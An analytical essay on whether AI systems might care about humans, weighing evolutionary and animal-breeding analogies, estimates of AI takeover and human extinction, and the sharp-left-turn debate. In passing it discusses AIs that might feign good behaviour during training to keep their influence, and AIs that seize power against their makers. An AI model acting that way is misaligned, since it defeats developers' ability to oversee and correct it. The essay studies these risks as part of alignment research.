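In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how an AI that cared a little about people might harm them while trying to help. An AI that used a small share of its resources to give people what they want might grant every wish without safeguards, until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They compare such an AI to conservationists, who love nature but would gladly remove the larvae that eat their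 hosts alive.

Christiano replied that ordinary people who are trying to help someone will notice if that person hates the help, and will try something else. Soares had a subtler failure in mind, in which creatures with muddled preferences agree to every step and end up with an outcome they would have refused at the start. That could well happen, but Christiano had asked only whether the result would be as bad as death for the creatures, and avoiding that takes much less wisdom than guiding them to a wonderful future. Another reader added that a helper who fears doing harm can always leave the creatures alone. By the end, Soares was a little more ready to believe that an unaligned AI would keep people and warp them, though he still doubted that anyone would like the result.

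Farm animals are a harder case for Christiano than Soares's fish. A pig makes its wish to live fairly plain, and people kill pigs in enormous numbers. Christiano answers that people kill livestock for a significant benefit and would not do so for an arbitrarily small one. One critic replied that humanity may well spend more than a millionth of its resources on animal welfare, but spends far more on eating animals. Both points are fair, and together they suggest that small amounts of human-style kindness protect the weak only while nobody powerful wants anything from them. A great deal therefore depends on whether sparing people would take as few resources as Greenblatt thinks.

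### Ten causes, added or multiplied

Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to about ten circumstances, including that early humans traded favours, understood one another through empathy and later acquired religions that preached universal concern. Because so much had to happen, he thinks other species would seldom develop the same kindness. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky gives evolved aliens perhaps a 5 percent chance of being nice and AIs almost none. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, he and Soares write that they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 percent of alien species cared about creatures like us.

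Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same list. If ten separate circumstances each made humans a bit kinder, other species will have had other circumstances that did the same, and the differences between species will tend to average out. A single decisive cause would leave more room for humans to be extreme. He also thinks it odd to call kindness super weird after naming several independent ways to produce it.

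If a single cause contributes ten units of kindness and half of all species have it, half score ten and the rest score zero. If there are instead ten independent causes worth one unit each, and each species has an even chance of having each one, the average is still five, but about two thirds of species score between four and six, and only one in 1,024 scores zero.

The result reverses if the causes multiply, so that kindness needs all ten. Then only one species in 1,024 is kind, or one in ten billion if each cause occurs in just a tenth of species. Christiano asserts that the causes on the list look additive, which is plausible for some of them, since people without a universalist religion still help strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares describe something closer to the multiplicative case, in which love of kin, mates and friends broadened into general goodwill because human brains were then at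 a particular stage of sophistication. We can't decide between these accounts with statistics, but we might by studying how humans became kind.

Averaging also assumes that a species gets each cause independently of the others. An AI might lack all ten at once because it was never a social animal. Christiano responds that AIs have causes of their own, because developers select them for behaviour that people like and many learn by imitating human writing. He sees no reason why those pressures should be worse at producing kindness than the ones that acted on early humans. If he is right, an AI has other chances of becoming kind, but his argument then relies on facts about how companies train AI rather than on the human example.

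### One species and eight billion people

The roughly eight billion people alive today, most of whom care about somebody, count as a single example of prosocial general intelligence. They inherited their brains from the same ancestors, and whatever made those ancestors kind happened once. Studying more people therefore does not provide a second, independent origin.

If any two cases in a sample have a correlation of ρ, then n cases give as much information about the average as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, eight billion people give as much information as two independent cases. All humans share everything that matters to the question of whether some quite different process would also produce a mind that cares, so on that question the correlation is effectively 1 and eight billion people give only as much information as one case.

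The sample size is much closer to eight billion than to one when the question is how people differ. Pope emphasises that people vary in their genes, reward circuits and upbringing, so each life is a separate data point about how a brain's rewards turn into values. Researchers can compare twins, children from kind and cruel homes, or patients before and after a brain injury. Such comparisons can reveal which changes make a person more or less caring, which an engineer would need to know to adjust the mechanism. They are the best statistical argument for studying brains.

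These comparisons can't measure the effect of anything that all people share. Everybody has had a body that can be hurt, and nobody has survived infancy without an adult's care. If kindness depends on either of these, data about people won't show it, and an AI would be the first general intelligence without them. The variation between people that helps researchers is also a problem for engineers. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an engineer wants the same result every time, and the human process has produced people with very different values.

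### From evolved animals to trained machines

The sceptic who reached odds of 5,000 to 1 learned about a collection of minds that includes humans. Whether AIs belong to that collection matters more to her estimate for them than the rest of the calculation. If she thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the rate of kindness among evolved species also holds for trained machines, and otherwise keeps the estimate she had before seeing any species, she should put the chance that a given AI will be kind at about 5 percent. If she raises that 10 percent to 50, the estimate rises to about 25 percent. Even if she were certain that evolved minds are no evidence about artificial ones, she would only return to her starting estimate of about 0.5 percent, because she began with a 1 percent credence that half of all general intelligences are kind. She could reach one in a million only if she had ruled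 out that hypothesis from the start.

This supports Christiano's complaint about overconfidence but little else. He wrote that he could see the chance that an AI would care slightly going down to 50 percent, but not to 10. The human example alone does not justify a floor that high. A reader who took seriously the comparison with robot arms, which work without blood, could reasonably put the chance of transfer at 10 percent or less.

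Christiano did consider one difference between evolution and AI training important. Natural selection mostly shaped human motives before people were clever enough to see when kindness was a waste of effort. AI developers keep training a system as it becomes more intelligent, so they might train the kindness out. He thinks this would happen only if being kind made the system perform worse during training. That condition is reasonable, but developers who reward an AI for winning contracts or beating competitors may well meet it.

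The human example also covers only human levels of power and reflection, so it can't test predictions about what people or AIs would value with much more of either. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expects that a mind that reflected for long enough would lose its concern for existing creatures. He compares this to how people stopped making provision for gods in the sky because they changed their minds about what there was to care about, not out of cruelty. On reflection, he might not give special weight to the rats alive today, and an AI might come to feel the same about the people alive today. Greenblatt found it implausible that most humans would choose to end human life against the wishes of the living, however long they reflected.

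People who know the same facts about humans give very different estimates, because so much is left to judgement. Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 percent, though this includes the possibility that other civilisations would pay it to do so. He puts the chance that AIs' industrial expansion would wipe out humanity at about 15 percent, allowing for AIs that are too impatient, or too busy competing with each other, to act on such a motive. His total for extinction after a takeover is about 25 percent, because an AI might also want people dead or kill them while seizing power. A commenter on his post put the chance that the AI itself would care at about 1 percent. He argued that to make an AI care lastingly about people, its designers would have to do so much right that it would probably never have seized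 power, so a takeover is evidence that they failed. Christiano's reply to this kind of argument is that natural selection produced some kindness without anyone designing for it. That answers the claim that kindness can arise only by design, but the takeover is still evidence against the AI caring, because an AI that seizes power against its makers' wishes has already shown how it treats people who are in its way.

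## Whether humans are misaligned with evolution

Christiano saw in humans a reason to expect some kindness from AI, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares see a warning. The fourth chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the title "You Don't Get What You Train For". It compares AI training with natural selection, roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured people whose genes spread.
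2. Those people did not themselves want to spread genes. They wanted things that usually led to surviving children in the conditions of the time, such as sex, sweet food and friends.
3. Their descendants became clever enough to get these things without the genetic benefit, and did so gladly.

Therefore, developers who train an AI until it behaves well may end up with a system that has a different goal, one that only coincided with good behaviour during training.

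Contraception is the usual example of human misalignment with evolution because it clearly separates sex from having children. Artificial sweeteners similarly separate sweetness from energy. A liking for sweetness led human ancestors to energy-rich ripe fruit, but their descendants drink diet cola, which contains almost no energy. Friendship is a less clear example, but someone with a dozen close friends and no children doesn't feel that the friendships have failed.

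Soares imagines offers that a creature that cared only about spreading its genes would accept. In the first, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that finds safe places with plenty of food more reliably. If you worry that potential partners will find you dull, the person will also make you more attractive in other ways, by exactly enough to cancel the loss. Soares would refuse. He then asks whether you would let someone kill you now if a being made of the same atoms would go on to spread your genes as widely as possible, which is about the best offer such a creature could imagine.

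Hardly anyone disputes that people would turn these offers down. By the late 1980s, Cosmides and Tooby, who see the mind as a set of specialised mechanisms, had rejected the idea that animals are fitness maximisers. Soares makes the more controversial claim that the future would not be very good if an AI cared about human goodness only in the way that people care about spreading their genes. He argues that small mismatches grow when an agent gains the power to pursue what it wants to an extreme. Loving one's children and spreading one's genes were almost the same thing for an ancestral parent. But if children could move from their bodies into computers and leave their genomes behind, most parents would go on loving them even though the genes were gone.

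### Eight billion people and 2.25 births per woman

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell called human evolution a case of alignment success. He measured success by the number of copies of a species' defining genes. By that measure, humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical great ape species. UN projections put the world's population at 8.3 billion in 2026, according to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026), and the UN (2024) expects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The failure that alignment researchers fear would be a score of zero, which means extinction. Cannell argued that if intelligence commonly led to that failure, archaeologists might have found ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants that had stopped breeding. They have found none, but we would also expect this if no earlier species became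 that intelligent.

Critics point to birth rates instead. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* gives a global average of 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself where few children die, and the world as a whole needs slightly more. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* notes that more than half of all countries and areas are already below 2.1.

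In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimated that global fertility had fallen below replacement for the first time. They expect the population to peak in 2056, three decades before the UN's date (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). A Chinese news report on their paper, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026), gives their estimate for 2026 as about 2.2 births per woman or lower and their peak population as nine billion. They also found that fertility was still trending down in 219 countries and areas, with no clear sign of a lasting recovery in any of them.

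Human desires drove both the rise in population and the fall in births. People wanted their children to live, so they used clean water and vaccines, and the population grew. Many also wanted small families, so they used contraception. Greater intelligence helped spread human genes only where people happened to want something that had that effect.

One critic of Cannell objected that a head count is the wrong measure. Natural selection makes some gene variants more common relative to others, which need not increase the number of people. Suppose a variant gives its carriers 5 percent more children than non-carriers, but lowers everyone's birth rate as it spreads, eventually by 10 percent. In a simple model, the variant spreads from 1 to 99 percent of the population in just under 190 generations. Carriers then have 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 times as many children as people had at the start, so a population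 that used to be stable shrinks by 5.5 percent a generation and may go extinct, even though selection favoured the variant throughout.

Cannell called this a nitpick, since humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. He added that groups and species also compete, which selects against variants that ruin the population carrying them. The critic answered that most selection occurs within species, and that one can make any search look successful by picking its most extreme result and calling that the aim. Cannell's count shows that a species can become vastly more intelligent and flourish, but not that its members want what selection favoured, which is what the argument from contraception is about.

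Some people do seem to pursue something close to genetic success, and he gave the example of the old nobility, who often talked about bloodlines. But a nobleman who cared about his genes would have valued his daughters' children as much as his sons', and his illegitimate children as much as his heirs. Many noblemen cared far more about the family name and the estate.

Several readers added that low fertility should correct itself, because people who want more children will leave more descendants who are like them. This is true, but the correction would be slow. Suppose 1 percent of people inherit a stronger wish for children and raise three each, while everyone else raises two. Even if their children always inherited the wish, this group would need about 11 generations, or roughly 300 years, to become half the population. Real inheritance is much less reliable, so it would take longer. Global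 fertility fell by a third between 1990 and the UN's 2024 estimate, in little more than one generation. Natural selection still operates, but much more slowly than people change how they live.

### Whether natural selection has a target

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, thinks it is a mistake to say that natural selection aims at fitness. When soot blackened English cities, dark peppered moths became common because birds could not see them easily, and when the air cleared, pale moths took over again. Which colour was fitter depended on the environment. Selection can even lower average fitness. A bush that evolves a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water, so trees replace bushes. Once every plant has a trunk, the trees shade one another and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

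To show what fitness measures, Sotala imagines breeding moths for pale colour. He starts with 100 moths, and 60 percent of their copies of a colour gene are the pale variant. He lets all the palest moths breed, along with three quarters of the middling ones and half of the dark ones, and the pale variant rises to 67.5 percent. Each original copy of it has left 45 copies, against 32.5 for the dark variant. These figures are the fitnesses of the two variants. He was breeding for paleness, not fitness, and the fitnesses measure how strongly he favoured it.

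Sotala concludes that we should ask whether people still want the particular things natural selection led them to want, and he thinks they mostly do. In one 2022 survey, only 22 percent of respondents had no children and wanted none. Parents also limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, weighing children against other things they wanted. Foragers who could not carry several infants at once often let newborns die. This happened to about one child in five among the Aché of Paraguay, and anthropologists who studied the Ayoreo of Bolivia recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Sotala suggests that if human desires have lasted this well, an AI trained only on human values might keep those values even more reliably.

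His infanticide figures can also support the critics. A forager who abandoned a newborn during a bad season may have saved the older child she was still carrying, and so left more descendants. A couple in a rich city who stop at one child because they want to travel make a similar trade-off, but they leave fewer descendants as a result.

One reader made a similar point about the moths, that selection favoured whichever colour kept them alive rather than choosing colours at random. Similarly, training a program to play Go may favour a trick early on and penalise it later, even though it rewards winning throughout. The reader also said the argument doesn't require people to have acquired new desires. A system can behave differently once it is powerful without wanting anything new, as the AI chief executive did when it took over the share-price ticker.

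Sotala accepted that a desire can outlast the circumstances that made it useful, and that developers therefore can't count on an AI to keep serving the purpose they trained it for. But he rejected the stronger claim that human history gives a strong reason to expect the AI's behaviour to depart from that purpose beyond recognition. His position seems fair. People who love their children but have two instead of the eight they could manage have moved some way from what selection favoured, but they are still recognisably the descendants of people who had eight.

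### Learning that dies with the learner

Soares coined "sharp left turn" for a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve across many domains but its good behaviour fails to keep up. He cited humans as a precedent. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replied that the leap in human abilities had a cause that AI training lacks. The essay won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest.

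An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it has learned is lost when it dies. Only its genes pass to the next generation, and selection changes those very little at a time. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion of them in the time that evolution makes one. Once humans could pass on knowledge through teaching and imitation, what they learned began to accumulate. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived each generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers put most of their computing power into one large system and keep what it learns, rather than training billions of small systems and deleting them all after each step, so they can't get a similar speedup by starting to preserve lost learning.

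Pope uses the same two levels to explain contraception. Each person starts life with inborn rewards and learns in whatever surroundings they happen to have. A modern adult and an ancestral one are the results of two separate training runs with different data, so it is unsurprising that they behave differently. Nobody alive today lived on the ancestral savannah, so evolution did not train modern humans there and then release them into cities, where they misbehaved. In Pope's view, a single human life is therefore a better comparison for an AI, though he isn't especially enthusiastic about that comparison either and calls being more informative than evolution a "stupidly low bar".

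He compares the appeal to evolution with a warning about cars. Engineers hear that a company, EVO-Inc., built cars that sometimes exploded. They then learn that insane space clowns ran the company and had fitted landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers have nothing to learn from this, because they weren't going to use landmines.

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher in Prague, thought this account of human history was somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals had ways of passing on what they learned long before humans existed. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. In two areas of a monkey's cortex, about 10 percent of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which Kulveit takes as a sign of a large capacity for imitation. If monkeys could already pass on what they learned, the lack of that ability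 can't explain why they have no civilisation. One reader answered that these channels carry very little compared with speech, and that a dam doesn't teach young beavers how to build one.

Kulveit suspects that the important event was the appearance of ideas that could spread from brain to brain and improve as they spread, which amounted to a second evolution on top of the genetic one. He imagines a world where reciting a particular string of 128 bits gives the speaker a magical advantage. Creatures there might have had enough memory for the string for a million years before one of them stumbled on it and everything changed. If human history was like that, AI systems might go through a similarly sudden change. Nobody knows whether it was, so he thinks Pope can't rule this out.

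He does agree that genes relate to brains roughly as a trainer relates to the system it trains, and notes that evolution kept the two mostly aligned in every species but ours. *Biomimetic alignment* describes this 540-million-year record as encouraging and suggests that engineers study how natural selection achieved it. The difficulty is that humans, the one exception, are also the only species with general intelligence.

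In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, addresses Pope's claim that each person is a separate training run. If so, what people value depends on the details of their rewards and surroundings, and evolution settled much less in advance than one might have hoped. Developers will also train each new AI with new data and new methods, so he asks why Pope's claim should reassure anyone. He adds that the pressure to reproduce has never stopped acting on human culture. It used to constrain cultures fairly well, and celibate monastic orders, for instance, stayed small, but it constrains them much less now that culture changes faster.

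Pope found the question about fresh runs baffling, since a system's values must come from its training conditions and developers control those conditions. This is a good answer if developers understand how the conditions produce the values, but at present they understand this only in part, so they could control every detail of training and still be surprised by the result.

Mowshowitz also argued that evolution must be some evidence about AI. If humans had turned out to be consciously devoted to spreading their genes, he said, everyone would have taken that as good news about AI, so the actual outcome must be at least slightly bad news. Pope replied that, given how evolution works, people were almost certain to turn out as they did, so the outcome is no evidence about learning systems in general.

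Under Bayes' rule, Pope and Kulveit can both be partly right. Suppose someone gives 30 percent credence to a general tendency for capable learners to want something other than what their training favoured, and thinks this tendency would have guaranteed the human outcome. If she also thinks the outcome was 95 percent likely without it, her credence rises to only 31 percent. If she thinks it was 50 percent likely, her credence rises to 46 percent. The case of evolution is therefore weak evidence of such a tendency for anyone who accepts most of Pope's explanation, and stronger evidence for anyone who finds Kulveit's doubts convincing.

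Later developments in AI have also complicated Pope's contrast. Many systems now reason at length before answering, and one participant in the debate asked whether a very long chain of reasoning counts as the kind of fast inner learner that Pope said no sensible developer would build. Another replied that developers can train a system on the content of its reasoning, whereas natural selection can't correct an animal's experiences. This requires developers to be able to read the reasoning, and the second participant expected them to lose that ability because human language is probably not the best medium for every problem.

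### Two ways to draw the comparison

People who discuss human evolution and AI often agree about the facts but disagree about which part of the human case corresponds to the AI.

| | Evolution as trainer, human as AI | Inborn reward as trainer, adult values as AI |
|---|---|---|
| What does the training | Natural selection over many generations | Inborn drives over one life |
| What it changes | The genes with which the next generation starts | Connections in one person's brain |
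| How often | Once a generation | Perhaps twice a second, by Pope's cautious figure |
| What it favours | The spread of genes | Eating when hungry, warmth, company and so on |
| What came out | People who use contraception | Adults who often care about others, and some who don't |
| Who uses it | Yudkowsky and Soares | Pope and Turner |

AI training resembles a single life in most of these respects. A training program adjusts the same network that people will later use, millions of times, in response to what the network does. But the way the same developers arrive at their training methods resembles natural selection. They try different reward rules, keep the ones that produce models that perform well, and discard the rest, much as natural selection kept the drives whose owners left descendants.

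The comparison with a single life isn't wholly reassuring either. A person who refuses to try heroin because she cares about her work and family is turning down one of the strongest rewards a brain can deliver. Her values grew out of inborn rewards, but they are not a desire for reward. Defenders of the human example welcome this because it allows a person to care about a friend for the friend's sake. But it also means that a developer who chooses the rewards has not chosen the values, and inborn drives can reward cruelty as well.

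### Breeding on purpose

Neither column of the table includes anyone who was trying to make humans kind. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano considers this the most important difference between natural selection and AI training, because developers can shape an AI deliberately. He prefers a comparison with animal breeding. He thinks that if breeders had selected humans for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) over generations, people would quite likely have both traits across the range of present human behaviour. He also thinks the programme could plausibly keep working until far beyond present human abilities if the smartest of the friendly humans carefully continued it.

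Dog breeding is the closest thing to a test. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* (2026), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter, points out that people bred wolves for good behaviour around humans, in surroundings that humans had arranged. The resulting dogs meet their breeders' standard fairly well. They developed a strong oxytocin response to human faces, and they have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of stress hormones than wolves. Most breeds rarely attack people without provocation, and the exceptions are mainly breeds that people selected for aggression.

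The same essay argues that a superintelligent dog would probably not be safe. The dog might fill the world with perfect owners, who play with their dogs more often and love them more deeply than any human could, and then have no use for humans. This could happen because dogs love something about people but were not bred to want what people want for themselves.

AI developers have some advantages over dog breeders. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, while a training program can adjust every part of a network after each example. A genome is also too small to encode an idea as complicated as what humans want from a companion, whereas a language model can explain that idea in detail. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that because these models learn first from a vast amount of human writing, they need concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on, which makes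 their motives more likely to form around those concepts. Both essays acknowledge that a system can understand honesty without caring about it.

The biggest problem with breeding is that breeders select for what they can see. Christiano accepts in his own list that, above some level of ability, an AI with almost any motives would perform well in training, because performing well preserves its influence. Dogs don't fake gentleness for years until their owners are too weak to control them. Their history is therefore evidence of how well breeding works on animals that can't recognize what they are being selected for and fake it. Christiano's case depends on the friendly humans in charge staying ahead of animals that might be able to do this.

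He expects them to have time, because developers keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increases. A reader made a similar case in a comment on *Sharp Left Turn discourse*, Byrnes's January 2025 review of this debate. If abilities grow fairly smoothly, developers can learn from each generation of models and add whatever was missing before they train the next one. Someone replied, admitting to being uncharitable, that this amounts to saying there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet. But the reader had said the argument would fail if AI systems improved themselves without a human involved.

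### Bad at spreading genes, good to the neighbours

A couple who use contraception and look after the old man next door are kind, though they spread their genes less widely than they could. A perfect gene-spreader could not be prosocial, because it would help a stranger only when doing so benefited its genes, and it would care about its own children only as carriers of those genes.

The argument from contraception does not weaken the claim that prosocial general intelligence is possible, because humans would still be an example of it even if their motives had nothing to do with what selection favoured.

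The argument that humans are misaligned with evolution slightly strengthens the claim that brains are the best place to look. Someone who knew only that selection favours the spread of genes might have predicted that men would be eager to donate to sperm banks. To predict contraception, they would have had to know how people's minds work, which is what Turner and Pope want researchers to study. Under a different plan, engineers would put simple AI systems in a simulated society, let the cooperative ones multiply and hope that kindness evolves. The argument does count against that plan, because selection could again produce motives that nobody predicted.

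This argument counts most against the claim that an AI built on human social instincts would be safe. Human desires stayed much the same while technology changed what they led to, and a superintelligence would have far more technology. If it liked grateful company as humans do, it could make or simulate people who are grateful for anything, and enjoy them as sincerely as people enjoy diet cola. Soares calls such inventions "goodness-condoms". Whether the AI would want them depends on whether it cared about the people themselves or only about the feeling of being among them. Many humans care about the people themselves and would find manufactured admirers repellent, but designers would need Byrnes's unwritten textbook to know whether an AI would feel the same.

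## Why humans became kind, and whether it could have gone otherwise

Someone who looks after an old neighbour spends time and money that could have gone to her own children. In the simplest models, a gene variant that made people do this would die out, because in a mixed population those who accept help and give none do better than the helpers around them. This happens even though a population of only helpers would do best on average. Biologists have worked out several conditions under which helpers survive.

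Most of these conditions involve people who can do something in return. A superintelligence might have nothing to gain from people and nothing to fear from them, so the important case for AI is kindness to someone who can neither return the favor nor retaliate. Suppose a woman walking alone in a desert finds an injured stranger. He is too weak to threaten her, nobody is watching, and the two will never meet again. Sharing her water would lower her fitness by 1 unit and raise his by 3.

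### When helping pays

The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection can favour helping a relative when rb > c. Here b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper, and r is their relatedness, the chance that they share a given gene variant by descent. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1:

- For a full sibling, r is 1/2, and 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. This is more than 1, so selection favours helping.
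- For a first cousin, r is 1/8, and 1/8 × 3 = 0.375. This is less than 1, so it does not.

For kin selection to favor helping a cousin, the cousin would have to gain more than eight times what the helper lost. For the stranger in the desert, relatedness (r) is about zero, so no benefit would be large enough.

Reciprocity can favour helping non-relatives if they are likely to meet again. Suppose that a person gains b = 3 from being helped and loses c = 1 by helping, and that after each meeting two people have a probability w of another one, which gives them 1/(1 − w) meetings on average. Two people who always help each other each gain 3 − 1 = 2 per meeting. A cheat gains 3 at the first meeting and nothing afterwards, because the other person stops helping. Helping does better than cheating when 2/(1 − w) > 3, which means that w must exceed 1/3, or c/b in general. If w is 1/2, people who help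 each other expect a total of 4 each, and the cheat still gets 3. If w is 1/5, they expect only 2.5, so cheating does better, as it does in the desert, where w is zero.

Reputation extends this to people who will never meet again, because a third party may reward the helper. Similarly, the probability that others know a person's record must exceed c/b, again one third. The outcome also depends on whom the community approves of helping. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) modelled competing groups and found that selection led to a simple rule, under which people gain a good name by helping those in good standing and lose it by helping those in bad standing. Under this rule, people would benefit from looking after a respected invalid in public, but not from feeding an outcast or from helping anyone when no one will hear of it.

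Partner choice comes closer to explaining why the woman in the desert shares her water. People choose whom to hunt with, marry and trust with their children, and they prefer partners who will not desert them when helping becomes hard. Someone who works out what they will gain from each kindness makes a poor partner. Selection might therefore favour real warmth, which would also move her to share when she gains nothing by it. This explanation works only if warmth is hard to fake, since an AI that could imitate it perfectly would attract the same partners without having it.

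Groups also compete. In one simple model, groups with more helpers grow faster and split more often, and helping can evolve if b/c > 1 + n/m, where b is the recipient's gain, c is the helper's loss, n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups. If b/c is 3 and groups can reach 20 members, there must be more than ten groups. The theory of cultural group selection applies similar reasoning to customs. Groups whose customs make members feed and defend one another expand, or their neighbours copy them. Newcomers tend to adopt local customs, which keeps groups distinct even where genes alone might not. A custom of hospitality could explain help for the stranger in the desert, but group competition can equally favour customs of robbing outsiders.

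None of these theories implies that the woman gains a direct advantage by helping him. But evolved motives often operate even where they bring no advantage. People enjoy diet cola, for example, though it has almost none of the calories that made a taste for sweetness useful. Similarly, she may pity a stranger as she would a cousin. To know whether human kindness was likely to extend to strangers, we need to know what the motive originally evolved to do.

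### Sharing the care of babies

The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy thinks the motive grew out of shared child-rearing, which biologists call cooperative breeding. In other apes the mother does almost all the work. In human societies, fathers, grandparents and others do about half of it after early infancy, according to *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*. Hrdy argues that helpers must have some motive to help, even if selection favoured that motive because the babies were relatives or because groups punished shirkers. This theory fits the desert case better than the others, since a baby can't retaliate and won't return the help for years. But a baby is usually a relative and will one day be a useful member of the group.

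Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, compared unprompted giving in 24 groups from 15 primate species, including three groups of kindergarten children in Zurich. They placed a bowl of food on a sliding board out of reach. An animal could bring the board closer by pulling a handle, but it couldn't reach the food from there, and the board slid back as soon as it let go, so pulling could only feed others. Each group had five sessions with 70 trials, alternating with five control sessions in which the bowl was empty. The researchers scored each species on the last two food sessions, because by then the animals had had plenty of time to learn that pulling brought them nothing.

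The amount of infant care by animals other than the mother predicted giving far better than any other factor. In a group of lion tamarins, small monkeys that raise their young together, food reached another animal in 98.6 percent of trials in the last session. Social tolerance and pair bonds also went with more giving, but neither had a significant effect after accounting for shared care. Human children gave about as much as the pattern in the other species would predict.

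This is the best evidence for any of the theories, but it includes few independent cases. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid* points out that, apart from humans, every cooperative breeder in the sample belonged to the marmoset and tamarin family, so their generosity may come from a single common ancestor. The same study found unprompted giving in the azure-winged magpie, which also shares the care of its young. This suggests that the trait evolved separately in that bird. However, *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* lists two cooperative breeders, meerkats and cotton-top tamarins, among the species that have failed tests of this kind.

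A note on the 2014 data, *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014* (2021), points out that 11 of the 15 species were represented by only one group each, and questions whether the result would hold with more. Work on chimpanzees gives reason to doubt it. In *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner* (2021), Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues gave three groups at a Zambian sanctuary a button that released fruit juice from a fountain too far away for the chimpanzee pushing it to drink at the same time. The 29 regular pushers pushed more when companions could drink than when the juice flowed where no one could reach it. One group provided juice significantly more often than the other two, and the least tolerant group favoured relatives more than a tolerant one did. After about a third of the 3,636 pushes, the chimpanzee headed for the fountain, perhaps hoping for a drink. Studying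 only one of these groups could have given a misleading picture of the species.

In *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* (2016), Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues object that wild marmosets and tamarins rarely give food the way they do in the laboratory. Wild adults give food almost only to the young, usually because the young beg or grab, and the adults often resist. If this is right, shared care may have produced only a fairly narrow urge to feed infants, and humans would have needed something more to become kind to adults outside the family. Burkart and her colleagues think the urge could have extended to everyone in the group, because forager bands included in-laws and others who were not blood relatives.

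*Social Structure Facilitated the Evolution of Care-giving* simulated four possible social systems for human ancestors to test where care for sick adults, who temporarily can't repay anyone, could evolve. In the simulations, such care evolved much more easily when relatives raised children together than under the other systems, including one in which people received help from random individuals. Once the care worked well, it could extend beyond the family.

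### Self-domestication and the foxes

The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks instead that human ancestors domesticated themselves when ordinary members of a group joined forces to kill violent bullies, which over many generations left people less hot-tempered. *Prosociality in a despotic society* describes the general hypothesis that selection against this reactive aggression made animals more tolerant, with helpfulness as a by-product. A calm temper would keep the woman in the desert from attacking the stranger, but she would share her water only if this selection had also made people helpful.

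The best-known experiment on domestication began in Siberia in 1959, when Dmitry Belyaev started to breed silver foxes for tameness. He began with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms and chose those that reacted with the least fear when someone put a hand into the cage. About 5 percent of males and 20 percent of females in each generation became parents, according to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*. Within about ten generations, some foxes craved human attention.

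Selection this strong can shift a population's average a long way. If tameness followed a bell curve, the chosen parents would have averaged about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. If the cubs inherited a third of this advantage, the average would have risen by nearly 0.6 standard deviations per generation, or 5.8 in ten generations. In a population of eight billion, the most extreme individual would be only slightly farther from the average. So Pope's hope of making care much stronger than it is in people is reasonable for traits that someone can measure and breed for.

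However, Belyaev started with foxes whose ancestors had been farmed for generations. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces them to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the 1880s. A 1922 photograph shows a fur promoter holding one of these foxes. Belyaev picked unusually calm animals from their descendants. When he tried the same thing with wild river otters, few of them bred and he gave up.

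Lord and her colleagues mainly challenged the idea that breeding for tameness also produces floppy ears, white patches and curly tails. Canadian farm foxes already had some of these traits, including white patches, which breeders had deliberately selected for. Critics replied that domestication could still have caused the traits, because the farm foxes were already partly domesticated. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of Lord and her colleagues' points about the foxes' history but calls their criteria too restrictive.

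Belyaev bred foxes to be friendly towards people, but a friendly animal can still keep all the food for itself. Bonobos offer a better test, since Wrangham and others have proposed that they domesticated themselves, a hypothesis which predicts that they should be generous. Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022), in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, gave a group of 13 bonobos two food-giving tasks, one of them the sliding-board test, and found no generosity among the adults. Bonobos may not even be especially tolerant. Van Leeuwen, Staes and colleagues (2023), in *Group-specific expressions of co-feeding tolerance in bonobos and chimpanzees*, found that the two species overlap in how peacefully they feed together, and that an animal's group predicts this better than its species. Selection against aggression may have made human cooperation easier, but it doesn't seem to be enough to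 make an animal generous.

### Clever animals that don't share

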